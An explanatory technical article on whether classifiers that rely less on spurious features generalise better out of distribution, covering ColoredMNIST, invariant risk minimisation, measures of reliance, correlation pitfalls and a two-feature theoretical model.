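# Whether models that rely less on spurious features generalise better out of distribution

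## Spurious features, environments and the claim being tested

A classifier learns to assign labels to inputs, such as animal names to photographs, by training on examples that are already correctly labelled. Some properties of the inputs correlate with the label in the training examples but not in other data. Researchers call these spurious features, and many assume that a model that relies less on them will be more accurate on data from a new setting. Experiments have given this assumption mixed support, partly because people mean several different things by it.

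*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual example of a spurious feature. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network trained on such pictures could learn to label green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel". It would make few errors on its training pictures but fail on a cow on a sandy beach. The background is the spurious feature, while the animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in every setting considered.

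An environment, or domain, is a setting that produces data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a camera location. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of cow photographs from different countries, with green pasture in 80% of the first set and 90% of the second. The difference is slight evidence that the link between cows and pasture is not fixed. Shuffling the two sets together, as is common practice, removes that evidence.

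In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the environments that supplied the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from an environment that supplied no training data. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents would measure its ID accuracy, while requests from ordinary users, which have more colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies, would measure its OOD accuracy. He also notes that OOD generalisation is impossible without assumptions, since what a system learns from the training data need not carry over to arbitrary test data. Methods in this field differ mainly in which assumption they make about what stays fixed between environments.

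Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training data from all environments and searches for the model *f* with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ penalises the distance between the prediction and the true label. Any feature that lowers the average loss will tend to get some weight, including spurious features such as the pasture in photos of cows. A model's reliance on a spurious feature is how much its predictions change when only that feature changes, for example when the same cow appears in front of a beach instead of a field. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in all environments.

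### Two meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious when it results from chance or a third variable rather than from one causing the other. In machine learning, the word more often means that the correlation does not hold in other data. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) classified 287 papers by their objection to spurious correlations. In 126 of them (44%), the objection was failure to generalise. Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. Objections in other papers were that a feature was irrelevant to the task, that its use was socially harmful, or that a human would not have used it.

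Some works use both meanings. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) first describes spurious features as ones that tend to change when real-world data shift, then introduces its formal definition with the statistician's phrase "correlations that do not imply causation". The image benchmark *Spawrious* (2023) starts from non-causal features that often occur with a class and calls them "spurious" only if a classifier treats them as a sign of the class, so whether a feature is spurious depends partly on the model.

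The two meanings often apply to the same features. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a collection of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually does not change the sentiment, so "pizza" does not cause the label. Its correlation with the label is also fragile, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein connects the two properties through the principle of sparse mechanism shift, which holds that complex causal systems consist of smaller independent parts and that a move to a new domain changes only a few of them. In language, how often topics and opinions occur together is more likely to change than what words mean.

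That is a reason to expect non-causal features to be unstable on the whole, but individual ones can be stable, and the symptoms of a disease are the clearest example. A symptom is an effect of the disease, so by the statistician's definition a classifier that diagnoses from it uses a non-causal feature. But if the disease produces the symptom in the same way at every hospital, the symptom may be among the most dependable inputs available. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) makes this point against the practice of keeping only causes as inputs, which would exclude the symptom. Bell and Wang give a non-medical example in which the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so moonlight predicts tides quite well although neither affects the other.

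Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out the medical case for skin cancer. Their example has two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The two patient populations differ in skin tone, which changes how one group of symptoms presents. A predictor that uses only the causes is invariant. If the other group of symptoms presents the same way in both populations, a predictor that adds those symptoms is also invariant and can be more accurate. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) introduced the term "stable blanket" for the set of inputs that predicts best while still carrying over between environments. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study people who change some of their own features in response to a predictor, as a driver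 might choose a different car to lower an insurance quote. They prove that, for two common types of motive, a predictor built on the stable blanket does at least as well as one built on the direct causes.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) defines a feature as stable when the probability of the label given the feature, P(Y | X), is the same in every environment, and unstable otherwise. By this definition, a symptom can be unstable even if the disease always causes it at the same rate. Suppose 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a fever. If 10% of visitors to a clinic are ill, a patient with a fever has the disease with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If an outbreak raises the share of ill visitors to 40%, that probability rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or about 84%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat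 at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) treats this kind of change as a separate problem, label shift, and corrects the classifier for the new prevalence. A symptom therefore counts as stable only if prevalence stays the same or the classifier is corrected for the change.

Causes can also be unstable predictors. Machlanski and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees a fixed relation between the label and its causes only when all of the causes are included, and real datasets rarely record them all. If an unrecorded cause varies between environments, the relation between the label and the recorded causes can vary too.

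A feature is spurious here if its relation to the label changes between environments, because OOD accuracy depends on how stable that relation is. A non-causal feature with a stable relation to the label is therefore not spurious.

### ColoredMNIST, a worked example

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a test now known as ColoredMNIST by adding one spurious feature, colour. They label digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip each label with probability 0.25. Finally, they colour each image red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

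Even if a model that uses only shape identifies every digit correctly, it will be wrong whenever the label was flipped. Labels are flipped at the same rate in every environment, so the model's accuracy is at most 75% in each. Colour depends on the label after flipping, so it carries information about the label that shape does not. A rule that uses only colour scores 80% and 90% in the two training environments and 10% at test.

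A model with access to both features is most accurate on the training distribution if it follows colour every time. With the two training environments pooled in equal parts, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 of all images, and the reverse is true in 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Colour is therefore right in about 65% of the images where the two disagree, so ordinary training favours always following it.

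The table shows these calculated figures beside the ones Arjovsky and colleagues measured. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes the network towards an internal representation for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment.

| Accuracy (%) | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow shape only (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
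| Follow colour only (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Network, ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network, IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Network, greyscale images only | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The network from ordinary training scores far below the 50% that guessing would give at test. Its accuracy is slightly above 85% in training, probably because it memorised some of the flipped labels, and slightly above 10% at test, which suggests that shape had some influence on its predictions. The IRM network scores about 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher at test.

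The accuracy of a rule that follows colour equals the rate at which colour agrees with the label, so it beats the shape-only rule in any new environment where that rate is above 75%. Eastwood and colleagues plot accuracy as agreement weakens across test environments, and they stress that the invariant predictor is not the best one even where agreement is weakest. With 10% agreement, someone who knew that colour had reversed could predict the opposite of what it suggests and score 90%. Ignoring colour is a safe choice when the test environment is unknown.

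A further problem is that IRM's advantage depends on how each method's settings, such as the weight of IRM's penalty, are chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reran the test with each of the three environments held out in turn. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 52.0% on the unseen environment and IRM 51.8%. When they chose by accuracy in the unseen environment itself, which requires using the test labels, the figures were 58.5% and 70.2%. This is probably because models that use colour score best on the training environments, so selecting on those environments discards the models IRM is meant to produce.

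### Three claims under one name

Arjovsky and colleagues write that the IRM network "relies less on the color and hence generalizes better". At least three claims pass under that "hence":

- (a) Across a collection of models, those with lower reliance have higher OOD accuracy.
- (b) Making a given model less reliant raises its OOD accuracy.
- (c) Withholding unstable or non-causal inputs from a model raises its OOD accuracy.

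Claim (a) is about a correlation, so a researcher can test it by collecting trained models and measuring each one's reliance on spurious features and its accuracy out of distribution, without altering any of them. Claim (b) is about the effect of changing the training, and claim (c) is about the effect of changing the data. All three hold on ColoredMNIST. Models that rely less on colour presumably have higher test accuracy (a), the IRM network beats the one from ordinary training (b), and the greyscale network beats the one that had colour (c). But ColoredMNIST has a single spurious feature, which is more predictive in training than the core feature and almost fully reversed at test. With less extreme data, some of the claims can hold while others fail, and evidence for one is then not evidence for the others.

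Suppose (a) holds in a collection where some models had seen far more images than others before the task began. The extra images might make a model both less dependent on backgrounds and better at recognising animals. Lower reliance would then go with higher OOD accuracy even if reliance had no effect on accuracy, and a penalty that lowered reliance in one particular model would not help. (a) can also fail while (b) holds, because models differ greatly in general quality, and those with higher ID accuracy often have higher OOD accuracy. If the best models in a collection happened to use backgrounds the most, lower reliance would not go with higher OOD accuracy, even though reducing it might improve every model.

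Claim (c) differs from (b) because a model can receive an input and give it almost no weight, whereas withholding the input also removes whatever was useful in it. Claim (c) also combines two instructions, to withhold what is unstable and to withhold what is non-causal, and the stable symptom falls under only the second. A small simulation by Machlanski and colleagues shows why this distinction matters. They generate an outcome *y* = *ax* + *s***b**·**r** + noise, where *x* is the feature they call causal, **r** stands for several features they call non-causal, and *s* sets the direction of the link between **r** and *y*. Training data have *s* = 1. Linear regression on all the features predicts better than regression on *x* alone if *s* is still 1 at test, but worse if *s* becomes −1. The result depends on whether the link between **r** and *y* is stable, and the labels "causal" and "non-causal"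 explain little of it, since **r** enters the equation for *y* just as *x* does.

Keeping the claims apart also helps explain why, on realistic benchmarks, ordinary training often matches the many methods built to stop models from using spurious features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none of eight alternatives beat ordinary training's average by more than one point. This result still motivates much recent work, including newer benchmarks such as *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). Kostin and colleagues give two reasons for it. The available training environments typically do not contain enough information to identify which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may predict only weakly in the environment where the model is used. These reasons have different consequences for claim (b). If the first is right, the methods may never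 have reduced reliance on the features that matter, so their poor results leave (b) untested. If the second is right, accuracy did not improve even though the methods did reduce that reliance.

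## How reliance is measured and how it is correlated with accuracy

To test whether models that rely less on spurious features have higher OOD accuracy, a researcher needs a measure of each model's reliance and a statistic that relates reliance to accuracy. Several options exist for each, and different choices can rank the same models differently. Some combinations also produce a strong correlation because of how they are calculated, regardless of what the models have learned.

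For squared error, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a definition that matches the idea of reliance closely. Let h be a model's prediction and y the true value. Let h̄ be the average of the model's predictions over the values that the spurious feature takes in the new environment, for given core features. Then

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is the reliance, which is the variation in the prediction that comes from the spurious feature alone. It cannot be negative, so a model with any reliance has a larger error than the same model with its reliance averaged away. But the equation holds only if the spurious feature carries no information about y in the new environment beyond what is in the core features. Otherwise the sum has a further term, −2E[Cov(h, y | core features)], which can outweigh the reliance if the spurious feature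 still helps to predict y.

Computing h̄ requires many versions of each input that differ only in the spurious feature. Few datasets contain such versions, so most studies use a substitute.

### Gaps in accuracy

The simplest substitute needs only labels for the spurious feature. The researcher splits the test data by whether the feature agrees with the label (cows on grass) or disagrees with it (cows on sand) and subtracts:

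gap = accuracy where the feature agrees − accuracy where it disagrees

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, use a version of this for models that answer questions about a passage of text. They split an in-distribution test set into questions that a known shortcut can solve and questions that it cannot. One such shortcut is to pick a phrase that appears near words from the question. Their score is the drop in accuracy from the first group to the second, divided by the accuracy on the first.

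The two groups may differ in difficulty as well as in the spurious feature. If cows on beaches tend to be smaller in the frame, a model that ignores the background will still show a gap in accuracy between the groups. Measured reliance also depends on whether the gap is absolute or relative. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 50% to 40% are both 10 points, but the relative drops are 11% and 20%, so a relative gap makes weaker models look more reliant.

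*Correlation or Causation* (2025) removes the difference in difficulty between groups by testing language models twice on the same mathematics problems, the second time with one or two irrelevant numerical conditions added. The score is again the relative drop in accuracy. A model that fails nearly every problem in both versions can have a drop of zero, so the paper counts a model's reasoning as sound only if its accuracy is high and its drop is small. A drop could still come from the longer text rather than from a learned shortcut.

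An accuracy gap counts every error, including errors that have nothing to do with the spurious feature. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts only errors towards the label that the feature is associated with. In Eisenstein's restaurant reviews, for example, "pizza" goes with positive sentiment, so the method tests whether the classifier mislabels negative reviews as positive more often when they mention pizza. Negative reviews that mention pizza might be milder than other negative reviews, which would raise the error rate even if the classifier didn't rely on the word. *UNMASK* therefore uses the comparison only as a screen, then alters the texts for the features that pass.

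### Changes in predictions

Altering the input leads to the flip rate. If xᵢ′ is the input xᵢ with its spurious feature swapped, for instance the same cow pasted onto a beach, and ŷ is the predicted class, then

flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ(xᵢ) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ′)]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The flip rate needs no correct labels, and because it compares each input with itself, differences in difficulty between groups do not enter. Its quality depends on the edit, since a pasted cow may have a visible outline that changes the prediction by itself. The flip rate also does not register a change that stops short of a different class, such as a fall in the probability of "cow" from 95% to 55%.

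Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, add confidence to the comparison. Their effective invariance (EI) uses p̂, the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the original image, and p̂ₜ, the same quantity for the transformed image:

EI = √(p̂ₜ · p̂) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 otherwise

A model's effective invariance (EI) score is the average over all test images. Deng and colleagues designed EI to replace distances, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, between the model's full sets of output probabilities for an original image and its transformed version. Such a distance can be small when the model is unsure about both images, even if its predicted class changes.

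High EI indicates low reliance only loosely, because EI also depends on confidence. If two models' outputs do not change at all under a transformation, neither model relies on what it alters, but if one is 90% confident in its predictions and the other 50%, they score 0.9 and 0.5. More accurate models are often more confident, so confidence could explain part of a correlation between EI and accuracy, although Deng and colleagues found that average confidence alone did not track OOD accuracy closely. The transformations also do not isolate spurious features. They rotate images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or remove the colour, and colour is partly a core feature for a class such as lemons.

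### Information in a representation

Other measures look inside the model, at the representation φ(X) that a network computes from an input X before its final layer assigns a class. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, define the variation of a representation as a conditional mutual information:

variation = I(φ(X); E | Y) = H(E | Y) − H(E | φ(X), Y)

Here E is the environment, Y is the label, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The variation is how much information the representation gives about the environment once the label is known. It is zero if, for each label, the representation has the same distribution in every environment. Reddy and colleagues estimate it by sampling up to 20,000 examples each from the ID and OOD test data.

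Variation can be high without any spurious feature. Suppose cows in two countries are mostly of different breeds. Among pictures of cows, a representation that encodes breed reveals the country, so variation is high, yet both breeds indicate "cow" equally well in both countries. The reverse happens with the fever example from the previous section. The outbreak does not change how common fever is among ill people or among healthy people, so the variation is zero, but it does change the probability of disease given a fever. That change is measured by a different quantity, I(Y; E | φ(X)), which Reddy and colleagues call concept shift. It is positive for the fever and zero for the breeds.

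A related approach measures how well a simple classifier, called a probe, can read a feature from the representation. *OOD-Probe* (2022) trains probes to identify the environment and correlates their accuracy with OOD accuracy. A successful probe shows that the representation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, if a representation holds one number for shape and one for colour, and the final layer gives colour a weight of zero, a probe can read the colour perfectly even though changing the colour never affects a prediction. A probe that is too simple can also miss a feature that the model uses but encodes in a complicated way.

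The table gives calculated values of these measures for four idealised classifiers on the two training environments of ColoredMNIST, pooled in equal parts. The EI values are for a swap of colours, with the confidence of each of the first three classifiers assumed to equal its training accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy gap (points) | Flip rate (%) | EI | Variation (bits) | Colour read by probe (%) |
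|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour, encodes only colour | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.014 | 100 |
| Follows shape, encodes only shape | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Follows shape, encodes both | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.014 | 100 |
| Always answers "0" with certainty, encodes nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 |

Only the accuracy gap and the flip rate separate the classifier that uses colour from all the others and give those others equal scores. The useless classifier has the best EI. Variation is tiny even for the classifier that uses colour, because colour agrees with the label at similar rates in the two training environments, 80% and 90%. Adding the test environment, where the agreement is 10%, as an equal third part raises that classifier's variation to 0.42 bits, although the classifier itself has not changed. A probe correctly predicts colour from shape alone for 67.5% of images, compared with 50%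 for guessing, because shape and colour both correlate with the label.

### Measures of association

Most studies that compare many models report Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points of a scatter plot follow a straight line. Accuracies need a transformation first, because a quantity with a ceiling can follow a straight line only over a limited range. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) applies the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In that paper, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy was much closer to a line after the transform. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), has nearly the same effect. Both transforms are infinite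 at 0% and 100%, so *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) clips extreme accuracies.

Rank correlations do not depend on the scale of the measurements. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs. Štefánik and colleagues use it to compare a ranking by OOD accuracy with a ranking by reliance. A few extreme models can create a high Pearson correlation but have little effect on ranks, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeat their analysis with Spearman's coefficient. A drawback of ranks is that they treat a difference of 0.1 points between two models the same as a difference of 10.

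Salaudeen and colleagues compute a 95% confidence interval for each correlation using Fisher's method, which converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3) for n models, and converts the results back to correlations. A correlation of 0.5 has an interval of 0.17 to 0.73 with 30 models and 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000. The method assumes that the models are independent draws from a population. If many of the 1,000 models are near-copies, such as successive checkpoints of one training run, they carry less information than 1,000 independent models would, and the true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates.

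Effective robustness serves a different purpose, which is to separate a model's behaviour on new data from its general quality. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy one would expect of an ordinary model with ID accuracy x. They fit β to 78 models trained without any special method for robustness. In the form that *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) uses, the logit of β(x) is w·logit(x) + b, with w and b taken from the fitted line.

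Taori and colleagues use two models to show why a baseline is needed. One model's accuracy falls from 80% in distribution to 75% out of distribution, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy but the larger drop. If the fitted line has w = 1 and b = −0.6, it predicts OOD accuracies of 68.7% and 83.2%, so the first model has an effective robustness of +6.3 points and the second −7.2.

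A model with high effective robustness can still have low OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of a model trained with some method minus that of the same model trained without it. On one test with video frames, models trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Relative robustness is directly relevant to the claim that making a given model rely less on spurious features raises its OOD accuracy.

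The baseline depends on which models the line is fitted to. To study the effect of pre-training (earlier training on other data), *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits its line only to models trained from scratch on the reference dataset. If the models being compared were trained on different data, a single "in-distribution" test set may be in-distribution for only some of them.

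Reddy and colleagues introduce the sign consistency metric for comparisons between sets of input features. They train models on three nested sets (causal features, arguably causal features, all features) and record a quantity m, such as variation or concept shift, for each. The metric is the fraction of comparisons in which m moves in its beneficial direction when the set grows:

C = (1/2|P|) Σ { 1[σ(m_large − m_small) > 0 on training-environment data] + 1[the same on test-environment data] }

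P is the collection of three pairs of sets, and σ is +1 for quantities that should rise and −1 for those that should fall. They then average C over datasets. They describe the metric as counting favourable moves that accompany gains in accuracy, but accuracy does not appear in the formula. A value of 0.9 means that m usually moved the right way as features were added, whether or not accuracy rose at the same time.

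If m were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance level would be 0.5 rather than 0. Three nested sets give three comparisons, but these are not independent, because if m rises from the first set to the second and from the second to the third, it must also rise from the first to the third. If the metric is averaged over six datasets and the three values are randomly ordered in each, its standard deviation is 0.09 when training and test data behave independently and 0.13 when they always agree, so a value of 0.65 would not be unusual by chance.

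For some quantities, even 0.5 is the wrong chance level. Adding features can never reduce the information that the full set of inputs carries about the label within an environment, or about the environment given the label (variation). Measured on the inputs themselves, the first quantity would score near 1 and variation, which should fall, would score near 0, regardless of accuracy. A trained representation can discard information, so the chance level for each quantity lies somewhere between its extreme and 0.5, and the formula alone doesn't determine it.

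### A correlation built into the definition

It is tempting to define reliance as the drop in accuracy from ID to OOD data, since spurious features are supposed to cause that drop. But OOD accuracy then appears on both sides of the correlation. Write I and O for a model's ID and OOD accuracy, and suppose that across models they are independent with the same variance σ². Then Cov(I − O, O) = −σ², the standard deviation of I − O is σ√2, and

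corr(I − O, O) = −σ² / (σ√2 · σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

The models could be random number generators, and "reliance" would still correlate strongly with poor OOD accuracy.

Medical researchers know the problem from studies of recovery after a stroke, where the change in a patient's score contains the initial score. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, give the general formula. For accuracies, with r the correlation between I and O and s the standard deviation of I divided by that of O, it reads

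corr(I − O, O) = (rs − 1) / √(1 + s² − 2rs)

| r (ID with OOD accuracy) | s (spread of ID relative to OOD) | Correlation of the drop with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.93 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | +0.22 |

When r is 0.9, the result ranges from strongly negative to weakly positive, depending only on which accuracy varies more between models. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that a test of whether the two accuracies are uncorrelated and have equal variances should compare the result with −0.71 rather than 0. They also describe the statistician Oldham's remedy, correlating the difference with the sum, I + O. That correlation is zero whenever the two variances are equal, whatever r is.

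Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, object that the shared term is only a matter of notation. If the difference is renamed Z, its correlation with O is unchanged, but the overlap is no longer visible. They accept that measurement error is different, because a chance error in the shared score enters both variables, but expect the effect to be negligible in most cases. They are right that −0.71 accurately describes the data, since models with low OOD accuracy do have larger drops. But the drop is not evidence about backgrounds, colours or any other feature, and calling it "reliance" implies a causal claim that the calculation cannot support.

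The accuracy gap between groups can have the same problem, because it is calculated from the same group accuracies as ID and OOD accuracy. In ColoredMNIST, let a be a model's accuracy where colour agrees with the label and d its accuracy where colour disagrees. ID accuracy is 0.85a + 0.15d and OOD accuracy is 0.1a + 0.9d, so the drop from ID to OOD is 0.75(a − d), or 0.75 times the gap. If a and d were independent with equal variance, the gap would have a correlation of −0.62 with OOD accuracy. A flip rate avoids this overlap because its formula doesn't include accuracy.

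### A correlation that runs through in-distribution accuracy

Better models tend to be better at everything. Suppose that across a set of models reliance correlates −0.8 with ID accuracy and −0.8 with OOD accuracy, and that the two accuracies correlate 0.9 with each other. The −0.8 with OOD accuracy looks like good support for the claim. The partial correlation measures what remains when ID accuracy is held constant:

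r(R,O | I) = (r_RO − r_RI · r_IO) / √((1 − r_RI²)(1 − r_IO²)) = (−0.8 + 0.72) / √(0.36 × 0.19) ≈ −0.31

Before adjusting for ID accuracy, reliance accounted for 64% of the variance in OOD accuracy. Among models of equal ID accuracy, it accounts for about 9%. With 30 models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation is −0.60 to 0.07, which includes zero, and with 150 it is −0.44 to −0.15. The estimate is also sensitive to the correlations used to calculate it. If reliance correlated −0.9 with ID accuracy instead of −0.8, the partial correlation would be +0.05.

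*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes this kind of adjustment when comparing language models' results on different OOD datasets. It predicts each OOD result from in-domain performance and correlates the residuals. Effective robustness is a similar residual, but its correlation with unadjusted reliance is weaker than the partial correlation. In the example above, this correlation would be about −0.18 if the baseline were fitted to the same models and the relation were linear on the scale used.

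Adjusting for ID accuracy can also reveal a relation that the raw correlation hides. Spurious features often raise ID accuracy. If reliance correlates +0.4 with ID accuracy and 0 with OOD accuracy, and the two accuracies correlate 0.8, the partial correlation between reliance and OOD accuracy is −0.58. Reporting both the raw and partial correlations is safer than choosing one, because the right choice depends on what caused what. If more training data lowered reliance and raised both accuracies, adjusting for ID accuracy removes a misleading association. But if lower reliance itself raised both accuracies, adjusting removes part of the effect under study.

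### Which models to compare

A correlation depends on how much the models differ. If the relation between reliance and OOD accuracy is linear with even scatter, and a study includes only models from a narrow band of reliance, the correlation shrinks to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of reliance in the study divided by that in the wider population. A correlation of −0.8 becomes −0.55 when u is one half and −0.32 when u is one quarter, although the effect of a given change in reliance is the same. A weak correlation among the ten best models on a leaderboard is therefore compatible with a strong one among models in general. Conversely, a handful of very poor models can produce a strong correlation that says little about the choice between good ones.

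Pooling different kinds of model can make a correlation between reliance and accuracy misleading. In the iWildCam data, which consists of photographs from wildlife cameras at different locations, Miller and colleagues found that models pre-trained on the large image collection ImageNet had a different linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy from models trained from scratch. A single correlation over both kinds would combine the trend within each kind with the difference between them. If pre-trained models also relied less on backgrounds, reliance could correlate with out-of-distribution accuracy across all the models without correlating within either kind.

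*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) warns about pools whose models were trained too similarly. If the models differ in only a few training settings, those settings may affect both the measure and the accuracy. A pool of checkpoints from one training run is an extreme case, because anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy.

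Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, varying architecture, pre-training and other settings. They required enough models that one more would change the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy by less than 1%, which took 1,010 models on one image benchmark and 610 on a set of tissue images. This guards against too small a sample, but the sample could still be biased, because the correlation can stabilise even if every new model is built and trained the same way. They therefore repeated the analysis with whole families of architectures appearing only in the data used to build it or only in the data used to test it. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions.

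Štefánik and colleagues took five of the thirty most-downloaded question-answering models and added models that they trained themselves under fixed settings. The downloaded models are more useful for choosing among existing models than for predicting what retraining one of them would achieve.

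## What theory says about when reliance helps and when it hurts

Whether relying less on a spurious feature raises OOD accuracy depends mainly on how well that feature still predicts the label in the new environment. A model with only two features is simple enough that we can calculate exactly where lower reliance switches from helping to hurting. It also shows how reducing each model's reliance can help even when the less reliant models in a collection are not the more accurate ones.

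### A model with two features

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a classifier receive two inputs:

core feature = *y* + noise

spurious feature = *a·y* + noise

Both noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of each other and of *y*. The number *a* is the strength of the spurious feature. It equals 1 in the training environment and can take any value elsewhere. When *a* is 0, the feature carries no information about the label, and when *a* is negative, its relation to the label reverses.

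The two features are equally informative in training, so the best classifier there predicts the sign of their sum. For a given label *y*, the sum has mean (1 + *a*)*y* and variance 2, so this classifier is right with probability Φ((1 + *a*)/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A classifier that uses only the core feature is right with probability Φ(1) in every environment.

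| Strength *a* at test | Equal weights, accuracy (%) | Core feature only, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.41 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| −1 | 50.0 | 84.1 |

The two classifiers tie at *a* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Reliance therefore hurts once the correlation falls below about two fifths of its training strength, even if it doesn't disappear or reverse. Above that, reliance helps, so a benchmark with a mild shift will favour the classifier that uses the spurious feature.

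Most models fall somewhere between these two classifiers. If the core feature has weight 1 and the spurious feature weight *w*, accuracy is

Φ((1 + *wa*)/√(1 + *w*²))

The derivative of the expression inside Φ with respect to *w* has the same sign as *a* − *w*, so accuracy rises as *w* increases to *a* and falls beyond it. Claim (b), that making a model less reliant raises its OOD accuracy, therefore holds exactly when *w* is above *a*. At *a* = 0.2, for example, accuracy is 80.2% with equal weights, 84.6% with *w* = 0.2 and 84.1% with *w* = 0. Some reliance is best here, but removing all of it lowers accuracy by only half a point, compared with more than four points for keeping all of it.

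The choice between the two classifiers in the table depends on which environments are likely. If *a* = 1 and *a* = 0 are equally likely, the expected accuracy of both is 84.1%. Any real chance of a reversal would favour the core-only classifier.

### Models of different quality

Under claim (a), the models in a collection that rely less on spurious features have higher OOD accuracy. The models in the collection may also differ in how well they extract the core feature, so let the core feature be *s·y* + noise, where *s* is larger for a model that recognises shapes better. The table gives calculated accuracies for four models when the spurious feature reverses at half strength, *a* = −0.5.

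| Core signal *s* | Weight on spurious feature | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 92.1 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 98.3 | 85.6 |

Removing the reliance raises OOD accuracy by 20 points for the weak model and 12 for the strong one, so claim (b) holds for both. But the strong model that relies on the spurious feature still has higher OOD accuracy (85.6%) than the weak model that doesn't (84.1%). In a collection of only those two kinds, lower reliance goes with lower OOD accuracy, so claim (a) fails. If all four kinds are equally common, the non-reliant models average 90.9% and the reliant ones 74.7%, so claim (a) holds.

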